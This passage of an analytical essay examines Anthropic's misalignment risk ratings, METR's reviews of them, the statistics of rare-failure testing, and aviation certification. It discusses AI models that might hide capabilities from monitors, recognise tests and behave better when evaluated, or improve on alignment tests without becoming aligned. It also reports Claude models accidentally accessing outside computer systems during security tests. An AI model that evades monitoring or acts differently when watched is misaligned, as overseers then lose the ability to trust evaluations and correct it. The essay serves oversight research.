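- Anthropic expects to prevent much of the harm because a model would have to try several times and monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. That expectation fails if the model can avoid detection.

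According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail along with this one, and it lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but finds the evidence limited, because it comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. Mowshowitz also rejects the rating that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists undetected, the company's methods have already missed something they should have found, so they are less likely to work at the next step.

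Part of the argument would hold even if Anthropic failed to notice some of a model's bad intentions. The company also reasons that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't good enough at them. A model that could hide its abilities would weaken this reasoning too.

Recent incidents give some evidence of how much Anthropic notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered in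 August while collecting material for METR, and these included the fourth case, from January.

The four cases show that serious misbehaviour went unnoticed for months, even though Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal it. Because of that finding, the cases don't show that the models have covert capabilities. Anthropic afterwards searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further case of similar or worse severity. This is considerably better evidence than the earlier search, but it still depends on the initial scan to flag the right transcripts and on one of Anthropic's own models to judge them.

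### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated this kind of risk several times in about a year. METR (2025) reviewed the first rating, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In April 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview and added that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep the risks low. The August rating is the first with a different label:

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
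| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Much of the press coverage led with the higher rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty and points to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Greater uncertainty can be a sound reason for a higher rating, since doubt about a very small estimate raises the expected harm.

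But Anthropic set these labels by judgment, and nobody could have derived the new one from the equations. In April, it thought the risk had risen but kept the label. In August, it changed the label even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Readers who had only the labels would have missed the increase in April, and in August they couldn't have told whether the models had become more dangerous or the company had become less sure of itself. The incidents were also about cybersecurity, which, as Mowshowitz notes, the argument's structure doesn't directly address. Anthropic was right to take them into account, but it evidently relied on a broader impression of its models than the equations contain.

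The two reports also estimate slightly different things. In February, Anthropic assessed "sabotage" and began its case with expectations based on earlier models and training incentives. In August, it assessed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and began with covert capabilities. The new argument may well be better, but a change of rating is hard to interpret when the question and method have also changed.

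Mowshowitz found that elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Since February's models cannot have changed by then, the revision shows that the original rating was less secure than it seemed. It is also a point in favour of written reports, because people can compare an old rating with what came out later.

### Why METR agreed

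On October 20, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

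The difference in grounds matters for the next model. If the risk is low because Anthropic's training produces well-behaved models, a more capable model trained the same way might be just as safe. But if it is low because the models can't yet cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens with every gain in ability. METR's agreement is therefore good news about the models of July 2026 but provides little evidence about the safety of models in 2027.

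Assessors can also agree on a word without agreeing on the size of the risk. Anthropic could mean 0.1% by "low" while METR means 3%. Mowshowitz, who read the public version, was inclined to call the risk "medium". That might reflect a real disagreement about the models or just a different use of the word, and without numbers we can't tell which. So we can't properly use the ratings to check whether independent assessors reach similar estimates.

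Earlier METR reviews had also judged the conclusion separately from the support for it. In 2025, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but disagreed with part of the argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) criticised the strength of the reasoning in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. The May review of the automated-research case, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did the same. The staff survey behind that case covered only 16 people.

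One explanation is that the conclusions were right but Anthropic argued for them badly. The reviewers could also draw on evidence from outside the reports, which would be a reasonable basis for their view. But in that case the written case did not establish the conclusions, and a reader who accepts them is mostly trusting METR's overall judgement of the models.

### What could outsiders see?

METR's access and Anthropic's control over publication differed a lot between the October review and the assessment of research acceleration on November 5:

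| | Misalignment review, October 20 | Acceleration assessment, November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Internal data, surveys and about 15 staff interviews, over about 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

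Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review, which outsiders can read in full, as "relatively lightweight". They could examine whether the evidence described in the internal report supported the conclusion, but not whether the description was complete, because they couldn't see the underlying records. METR had far more evidence for its November review, but the public saw only part of that review.

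When a company can veto reviews of its models, even if it never does, readers who see only favourable reviews can't tell whether the models are safe or the company blocked the critical ones. The published review contains serious criticism, which is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to protect its reputation. Jurkovic and colleagues also said that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process, and they expected different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced greater access for outside evaluators.

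Redaction is a harder problem because there are good reasons for some of it. In April, Anthropic said it removed text that would raise the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal team could see the removed passages, and outside reviewers have also had access to redacted material. For the March review, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, and after the 2025 review it judged the redactions justified on balance. Approval from an outside reviewer who has seen everything is a valuable safeguard, but the public still has to trust that reviewer.

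In November, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, which they did. METR also found, ETV Bharat reports, that the public risk report understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating. In both autumn reviews, the non-public evidence made the situation look worse than the public evidence did. Two cases don't prove a general bias, but they are a reason not to assume that non-public evidence is reassuring.

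Outsiders can't test Model 2 either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model externally. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so. Anthropic did include a review by Claude, which raised the concern that a model can get better at alignment tests without becoming better aligned. The concern is fair, but a model that Anthropic trained is hardly an independent reviewer of Anthropic's models.

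The public still learned from the report that Model 2 existed. It also learned, as The Next Web describes, that for eleven months the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million. Readers could not have learned any of this from a probability alone. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports and now thinks that was a mistake, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it didn't have to. The report also did more than advertise the company's safety, since Mowshowitz had expected better arguments and finished it slightly less confident that the risk was low.

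Preparing for an outside review can also uncover mistakes before the reviewer comments. Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering records that METR had requested, and might otherwise have discovered the incident later.

### Words or numbers?

The main complaint about verbal labels is that they hide differences that should affect decisions. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can both be called "low", but for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, they correspond to 80,000 and 8 million expected deaths. A government might accept the first risk and reject the second. Labels also make companies hard to compare, since one firm's "very low" may be another's "low". And a company can change its label without anyone being able to tell how much has changed.

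The reply is that a number would imply more precision than anyone can justify. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to feelings presented as numbers would apply to a company's staff as much as to a forecaster. Anthropic's own staff disagree on the figures, and Mowshowitz quotes the company as having no "consensus on a specific likelihood" for the dangers of automated research. If half of its experts put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 5%, the published average would be about 2.6%, which none of the experts believed.

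This reply is convincing against a single figure but not against a range. Anthropic could define "very low" as less than one in 10,000 and "low" as between one in 10,000 and one in 100, a range too wide to suggest false precision. METR and Mowshowitz could then say whether they disagreed about the models or only about the word, and readers could check whether the parts of the risk add up to the stated total. The ranges would have to suit catastrophes, though. In IPCC reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%, which is far too broad for deciding whether to release an AI model.

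Defining "low" would not supply the missing evidence. If Anthropic's case is as far from ruling out misalignment as METR believes, the company might be unable to show that the risk is below one in 100, even if its best guess is much lower. It would then have to report a range that extends above its definition of "low". That would be uncomfortable for a company that wants to release a model, but a regulator would learn more from the range than from the word "low".

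## How much can failure-free testing show about rare failures?

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found no further serious incident. Long records without a failure, of which this is a large example, are a common kind of evidence. They put an upper limit on the failure rate, but people tend to take them as a sign that failures don't happen. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, states that the model made no attempt to get around an automatic review of its actions. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite this among similar results in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* and object that "zero is not a rate". The upper limit is often higher than people expect.

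### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

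Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Reichherzer and colleagues mention an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed the behaviour being tested for in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the behaviour's true rate could still be as high as 3/2,800, or about one in 930.

Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes three billion failure-free hours, because 3/n has to equal one in a billion, where n is the number of failure-free hours. One machine running nonstop would need about 340,000 years to complete them, and a thousand machines would need about 340 years.

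Suppose a developer runs a million test episodes on an AI model without a failure. The upper limit is then three failures per million uses, or 3,000 a day if the model is used a billion times a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion failure-free episodes. A company could find 3,000 failures a day tolerable if they were rude answers, but not if they were working instructions for a pathogen.

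*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) points out that models with near-perfect benchmark scores may still differ greatly in reliability. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99.9% reliable, and 300,000 to show that it is at least 99.999% reliable.

### Testing software that must almost never fail

Computer scientists studied the aviation case in the early 1990s, when software was taking over the control of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure on a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines running at once. One failure is also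 too few to judge a system reliably. To reject a good system only 5% of the time, and accept one that is ten times worse only 1% or 2% of the time, testers would need 342 years with the 10,000 machines.

Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years to show up.

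Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. As with stacked AI safeguards, the benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in three billion hours. If two versions instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

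AI developers can run enough trials more easily than developers of aircraft software could, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Once released, a service with a billion daily uses produces three billion episodes in three days. But somebody has to judge whether each episode went wrong, and for a catastrophic failure, the developer needs the answer before release.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how likely a program that has run without failing is to get through a further period. They imagined an observer with no prior knowledge, who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer finds high rates less plausible than before. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives:

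chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support only an even chance of another thousand, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. They support 95% confidence for only the next 53 hours. The formula is almost the same for separate trials, so a million failure-free test episodes support an even chance of a second failure-free million. A model used a billion times a day gets through a million uses in less than a minute and a half.

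### What people knew before the test

Littlewood and Strigini admit that starting from such ignorance is unrealistic, so they also calculated what an observer would have to believe before a test to be satisfied after it. In one of their examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the program has passed a 1,000-hour test. The observer's estimate of that chance reaches 50% only because it was already 45.8% before the test, which added about four percentage points.

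Prior evidence can make a large difference to an AI estimate too. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either one in a million or one in 100 million. The chance of a million clean episodes is 37% at the worse rate and 99% at the better one. After such a test:

| Chance of the worse rate before the test | Chance after the test | Expected failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | About 280 |
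| 10% | 4% | About 50 |

Both totals are far below the 3,000 a day that the rule of three allows, but that is because the example excludes rates above one in a million. The developer would need separate evidence to exclude them. A critic could accept every test result and still reject the estimate by disputing the starting assumptions, so the developer has to defend those assumptions as carefully as the test.

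Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's record with earlier products adds less evidence than one might hope. If a method has produced n successes in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, the chance that the sixth is safe is six in seven, provided it is similar enough to count as another attempt of the same kind. They note that no convincing measure of similarity exists even for ordinary software. Developers build new AI models to do things the old ones couldn't, which makes the comparison weaker still.

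Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety has to come from separate protection. This advice is sensible for AI too, provided that the model can't defeat the separate protection.

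### Extrapolating from near misses

The classic studies mostly counted failures, but AI developers can also measure near misses. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. So a question that got a harmless answer may have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each question 10,000 times by random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

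Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred:

1. Measure each test question's elicitation probability p, the chance that it brings out the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the test questions, and fit a straight line.
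4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods from smaller ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest question in a typical hundred has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one in 10,000 chance. The line then gives:

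| Number of questions | Highest chance of a harmful answer | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer with a thousand test questions would probably see no harmful answer, but could still predict trouble at a million.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the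 average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

The test questions and the later ones also came from the same source, and the method did worse on messages from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used messages with a "toxic" label and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. One possible cause is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one message in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a million test messages will probably include none, and the line will describe only ordinary messages. Ten billion real messages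 will include about a hundred that defeat the safeguards.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60, but the typical improvement for a small model on the toxic messages was only a factor of 3.3. The idea is promising because a predictable model is easier to regulate than one that is merely safer on average. However, a kind of input missing from both the training and test data could still cause unexpected failures.

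### Making rare failures common

Researchers can also make failures more frequent, count them, and correct for the change. The standard technique is importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 answers, and an altered version does so once in ten. A researcher samples 1,000 answers from the altered version and finds 100 harmful ones. If each of these was 10,000 times more likely under the altered version, each counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 answers, or one in 100,000, which is the original model's rate. A thousand answers from the original model would probably have contained no failures.

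*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of such methods on tiny models with one to four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token, and could run the model only about 65,000 times. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about four billion random inputs per test. Importance sampling over inputs did best. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the model's internal values did worse, but still beat plain sampling.

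Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the failure, and some may be practically impossible to find. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that methods that don't depend on finding such inputs could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour. In 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addressed the same problem by splitting a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion might become nine steps that each have a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened.

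Other recent work studies full answers from larger models. Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of several models by shifting their internal activity towards compliance with harmful requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching estimates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the unaltered model and devote more of their samples to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

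Reichherzer and colleagues measure how safety training changed a model's choice of tokens, then reverse that change and push further in the same direction until failures become common. From about 1,000 of the resulting answers, they estimate how often the safety-trained model fails. They compared 41 estimates with direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. That is impressive accuracy for so few answers, but at a billion uses a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The aviation target is 10,000 times stricter if an hour of flight counts as one use.

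The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives the example of an altered model that says "numbskull" more and more often but never says "buffoon". Researchers who extrapolate from it will miss every "buffoon" from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues saw a similar problem in longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and the altered model didn't always reproduce them. The most worrying catastrophic failures may well be ones that no altered model has shown.

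### Which assumptions hold for AI models?

The rule of three requires independent trials. A developer can make episodes close to independent by starting each one afresh, but the test scenarios also have to be independent. If a million episodes consist of 1,000 scenarios repeated 1,000 times each, the developer has tried only 1,000 situations. Even if none produced a failure, up to 0.3% of all situations could still be dangerous under the rule. Failures in real use can also cluster, because someone who finds a phrasing that defeats the safeguards can reuse or share it.

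Failure-free testing also assumes that test conditions match real use, and this assumption is much weaker for AI models. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't carry over to another. For language models, rewording a question can be enough to change the failure rate. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. That was the worst result from 25 rewordings, but an attacker would also search for the wording that works best. Records of past use can represent ordinary users fairly well, but they can't provide a fixed failure rate for attackers who change their approach after every refusal. Jones and colleagues left such attackers out of their tests.

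The rule also requires someone to notice every failure. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts were independent trials and its search caught everything, the rule would give an upper limit of about one in 160 million on the rate of further incidents. If the search caught only a tenth of them, the limit would be about one in 16 million. The AI models that judge such transcripts make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that a judge misses.

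The system must not change between testing and use. A version of a model meets this condition if its developer leaves it alone, but developers change a model's instructions, connect it to new tools and replace it within months. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can rule this out without another long run of testing. Strictly speaking, each update resets the count of failure-free episodes to zero. Developers can carry over some confidence from the old version, but only by arguing that the change was harmless.

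Finally, the system must behave the same whether or not anybody is testing it. Aircraft software in 1993 could not react to being tested, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic act over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet in use. A model that behaves well only in tests would then have a small but measurable chance of failure. However, they have tried their methods only on single-token outputs, and acknowledge that the behaviour people fear probably involves long chains of actions.

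## How does aviation certify failure rates that no test could show?

Regulators approve airliners against a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, although no manufacturer could fly a new aircraft long enough to demonstrate that rate. Manufacturers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts they can test. They also have to satisfy rules that apply whatever the calculation shows. The calculation excludes some of the hardest problems, including software errors.

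Section 25.1309 of the American standards for large aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures put the aircraft in, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, so the word covers far smaller disasters than it does in debates about AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the same two conditions in CS 25.1309, which appears in its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

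Neither rule gives a figure for "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on how to comply, defines an extremely improbable condition as one that is not expected to occur in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. Its numerical definition is an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

### Where one in a billion comes from

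British regulators arrived at the figure in the Concorde era, in three steps:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

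10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit was derived from the accident record, but the 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was chosen for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, its systems alone would cause a catastrophe once per million hours, as often as all severe accidents in the original estimate. Even 100 conditions at the limit would be too many for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, any one condition has about a 6% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet, but all 100 together would cause about six crashes. The system is only as safe as people expect if most conditions occur at rates well below the limit.

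The FAA therefore says the figures are not accident-rate targets. It has kept them because aircraft designed using them and the other rules have been acceptably safe in service. A regulator who wanted to set a similar limit for AI catastrophes would have no accident rate to start from and no reason to assume there are 100 ways a catastrophe could happen rather than ten or 10,000.

### From parts to a total

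A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list what each system does, ask how each function could fail, and put every failure condition into a class that determines how often it may occur:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
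| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

For the worst classes, the engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure condition and branches down to the combinations of part failures that would cause it. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if a main actuator fails when its backup has already failed unnoticed. The backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, so the chance that it is out of order is at most one in 1,000. If the main actuator fails once in a million hours, the total is:

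1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

With a check only every 1,000 hours, the total could be ten times the limit. The calculation therefore holds only if airlines follow the maintenance schedule, and the manufacturer has to make such checks mandatory. Hidden failures have contributed to accidents. Until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the rules, the agency could certify an aircraft that a hidden failure and one further failure could destroy.

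Multiplying the probabilities also requires the failures to be independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) opens with a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in June 1982, though the crew restarted them and landed. If each engine failed independently once in 100,000 hours, all four would fail in the same hour about once in 10²⁰ hours. But the aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which choked all four. Engineers therefore have to look for common causes of failure. The FAA's examples include a failed sensor that supplies data to more than one system.

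Under the ban on single failures, engineers must assume that any one part could fail on any flight, however low its calculated failure rate, and show that the aircraft would survive. Certain failures, such as a burst engine rotor, fall under separate rules instead, and engineers need not combine a single failure with extremely rare flying conditions. They can also leave out a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but they can't justify that judgement with a probability. Failures count as one unless engineers can show that they are independent. By that standard, AI safeguards that all depend on a model not hiding its aims would count as a single safeguard, and their developer could not multiply their failure rates to get one in a million.

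The FAA puts limited trust in the totals. It acknowledges that data on parts are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, so for the most serious conditions it can accept a total up to three times the limit. It still expects manufacturers to make cautious assumptions, and a total below the limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For emergency evacuations, where too many circumstances affect the outcome, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of probability estimates.

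Aviation regulators don't ask for the probability of pilot error either, because they consider such estimates unfeasible. If pilots can recognise a failure and respond without too much work, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. So aviation hasn't solved the problem of estimating human behaviour, and sometimes replaces an unknown probability with a yes-or-no judgement.

### Software without a failure rate

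A manufacturer can find out how fast valves wear out by running a thousand of them. Software instead fails when a particular set of inputs triggers a mistake that was there from the beginning, and testing can't show that such mistakes are rare enough. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which requires manufacturers to develop and check software more rigorously when its failure could be more severe.

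The industry's standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure could be. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at level D, where it would be minor. They have to trace requirements through the design to the code and back, to check that the code implements every requirement and contains nothing without a purpose. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning sounds only when the aircraft is low, its flaps are down and its wheels are up, there are eight combinations of conditions, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters.

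Meeting level A's 71 objectives doesn't give the software a failure rate, and nobody has a reliable way to convert them into one. More careful development probably leaves fewer dangerous mistakes, but the figure of one in a billion doesn't include the mistakes that remain. Aircraft engineers don't estimate a failure probability for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model. This undermines the usual reply to the accident argument, that AI developers should estimate a probability as aircraft engineers do.

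AI developers can't adopt DO-178C as it is, because nobody can trace one of the billions of values inside a neural network to a requirement. Aviation regulators are working on a substitute. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. European guidance from the same year proposes "learning assurance", in which the developer defines the conditions in which a system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and tests the trained system on separate data. The European agency first formally proposed such rules in November 2025.

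Learning assurance suits a network that recognises runways in camera images, because engineers can list the kinds of runway, weather and light it will encounter. They can't list what a general-purpose model will encounter, because hundreds of millions of people use it for whatever they like. Aviation's policy on machine learning therefore offers a way to certify narrow systems, but not yet the models behind most fears of catastrophe.

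### Prohibitions beside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine fixed requirements with probability estimates, in different proportions. In aviation, for example, a manufacturer must demonstrate that an aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely engines fail then.

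The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies most heavily on fixed requirements. It certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, so they exclude probabilistic risk assessments from certification. Engineers still use these assessments to decide how to improve a design against new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

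Touzet and colleagues want a similar mixture for AI, with proof that the worst outcomes cannot happen. They acknowledge that developers can't provide such proof today. A reactor's designers can list the accidents it has to withstand, but no one can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and a model may find a way around a rule. Even in aviation, fixed requirements don't reduce a risk to zero. An aircraft that can climb on one engine may still come down if birds disable both.

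Narrower prohibitions are more realistic. A developer could forbid connecting hacking tests to the internet, and an inspector could check the network before each test starts. Such a rule might have prevented the four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' computers. It would cover only one route to harm, but compliance would be easier to verify than the claim that a model's risk is "low".

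### What makes the numbers credible?

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, thinks people misunderstand why flying is so safe. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes the central problem as a "march of nines". To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. To reach one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also understand much rarer circumstances, such as an unusual combination of weather and material that slowly corrodes a part. Long before they reach one failure in a billion hours, their tests and models will probably have missed something important.

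Yet the most critical systems on airliners do seem to reach a billion hours between failures. Downer attributes this mainly to decades of learning. Engineers calculated what they could, then investigated accidents and near misses to learn what their models had left out. Manufacturers also kept their designs stable and delayed adopting attractive new materials and technologies, so that lessons from one aircraft applied to the next. Regulators could support these habits but not fully enforce them, because no rule can define exactly when a modification is "light". According to the publisher's summary of Downer's *Rational Accidents*, aviation's methods therefore transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe.

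The Boeing 787 fits this argument. Its lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, and Boeing had calculated that one would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In February 2013, American investigators reported that two serious battery incidents had occurred within the fleet's first 100,000 hours, about 200 times the predicted limit. Two events are a small sample, but they would be very unlikely to occur so soon if the predicted rate were right. The calculation failed on a part with which aviation had little experience, and the error became clear soon after the aircraft entered service.

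The best reply is that the FAA treats the calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement and designs that tolerate failures. The calculations also help engineers even when the total is inexact. A fault tree can show that two backups share a power supply, and engineers can use one to set the time between checks, as in the actuator example. Investigators also need such analysis to learn from accidents, because they have to know what the designers expected before they can find out where the designers were wrong.

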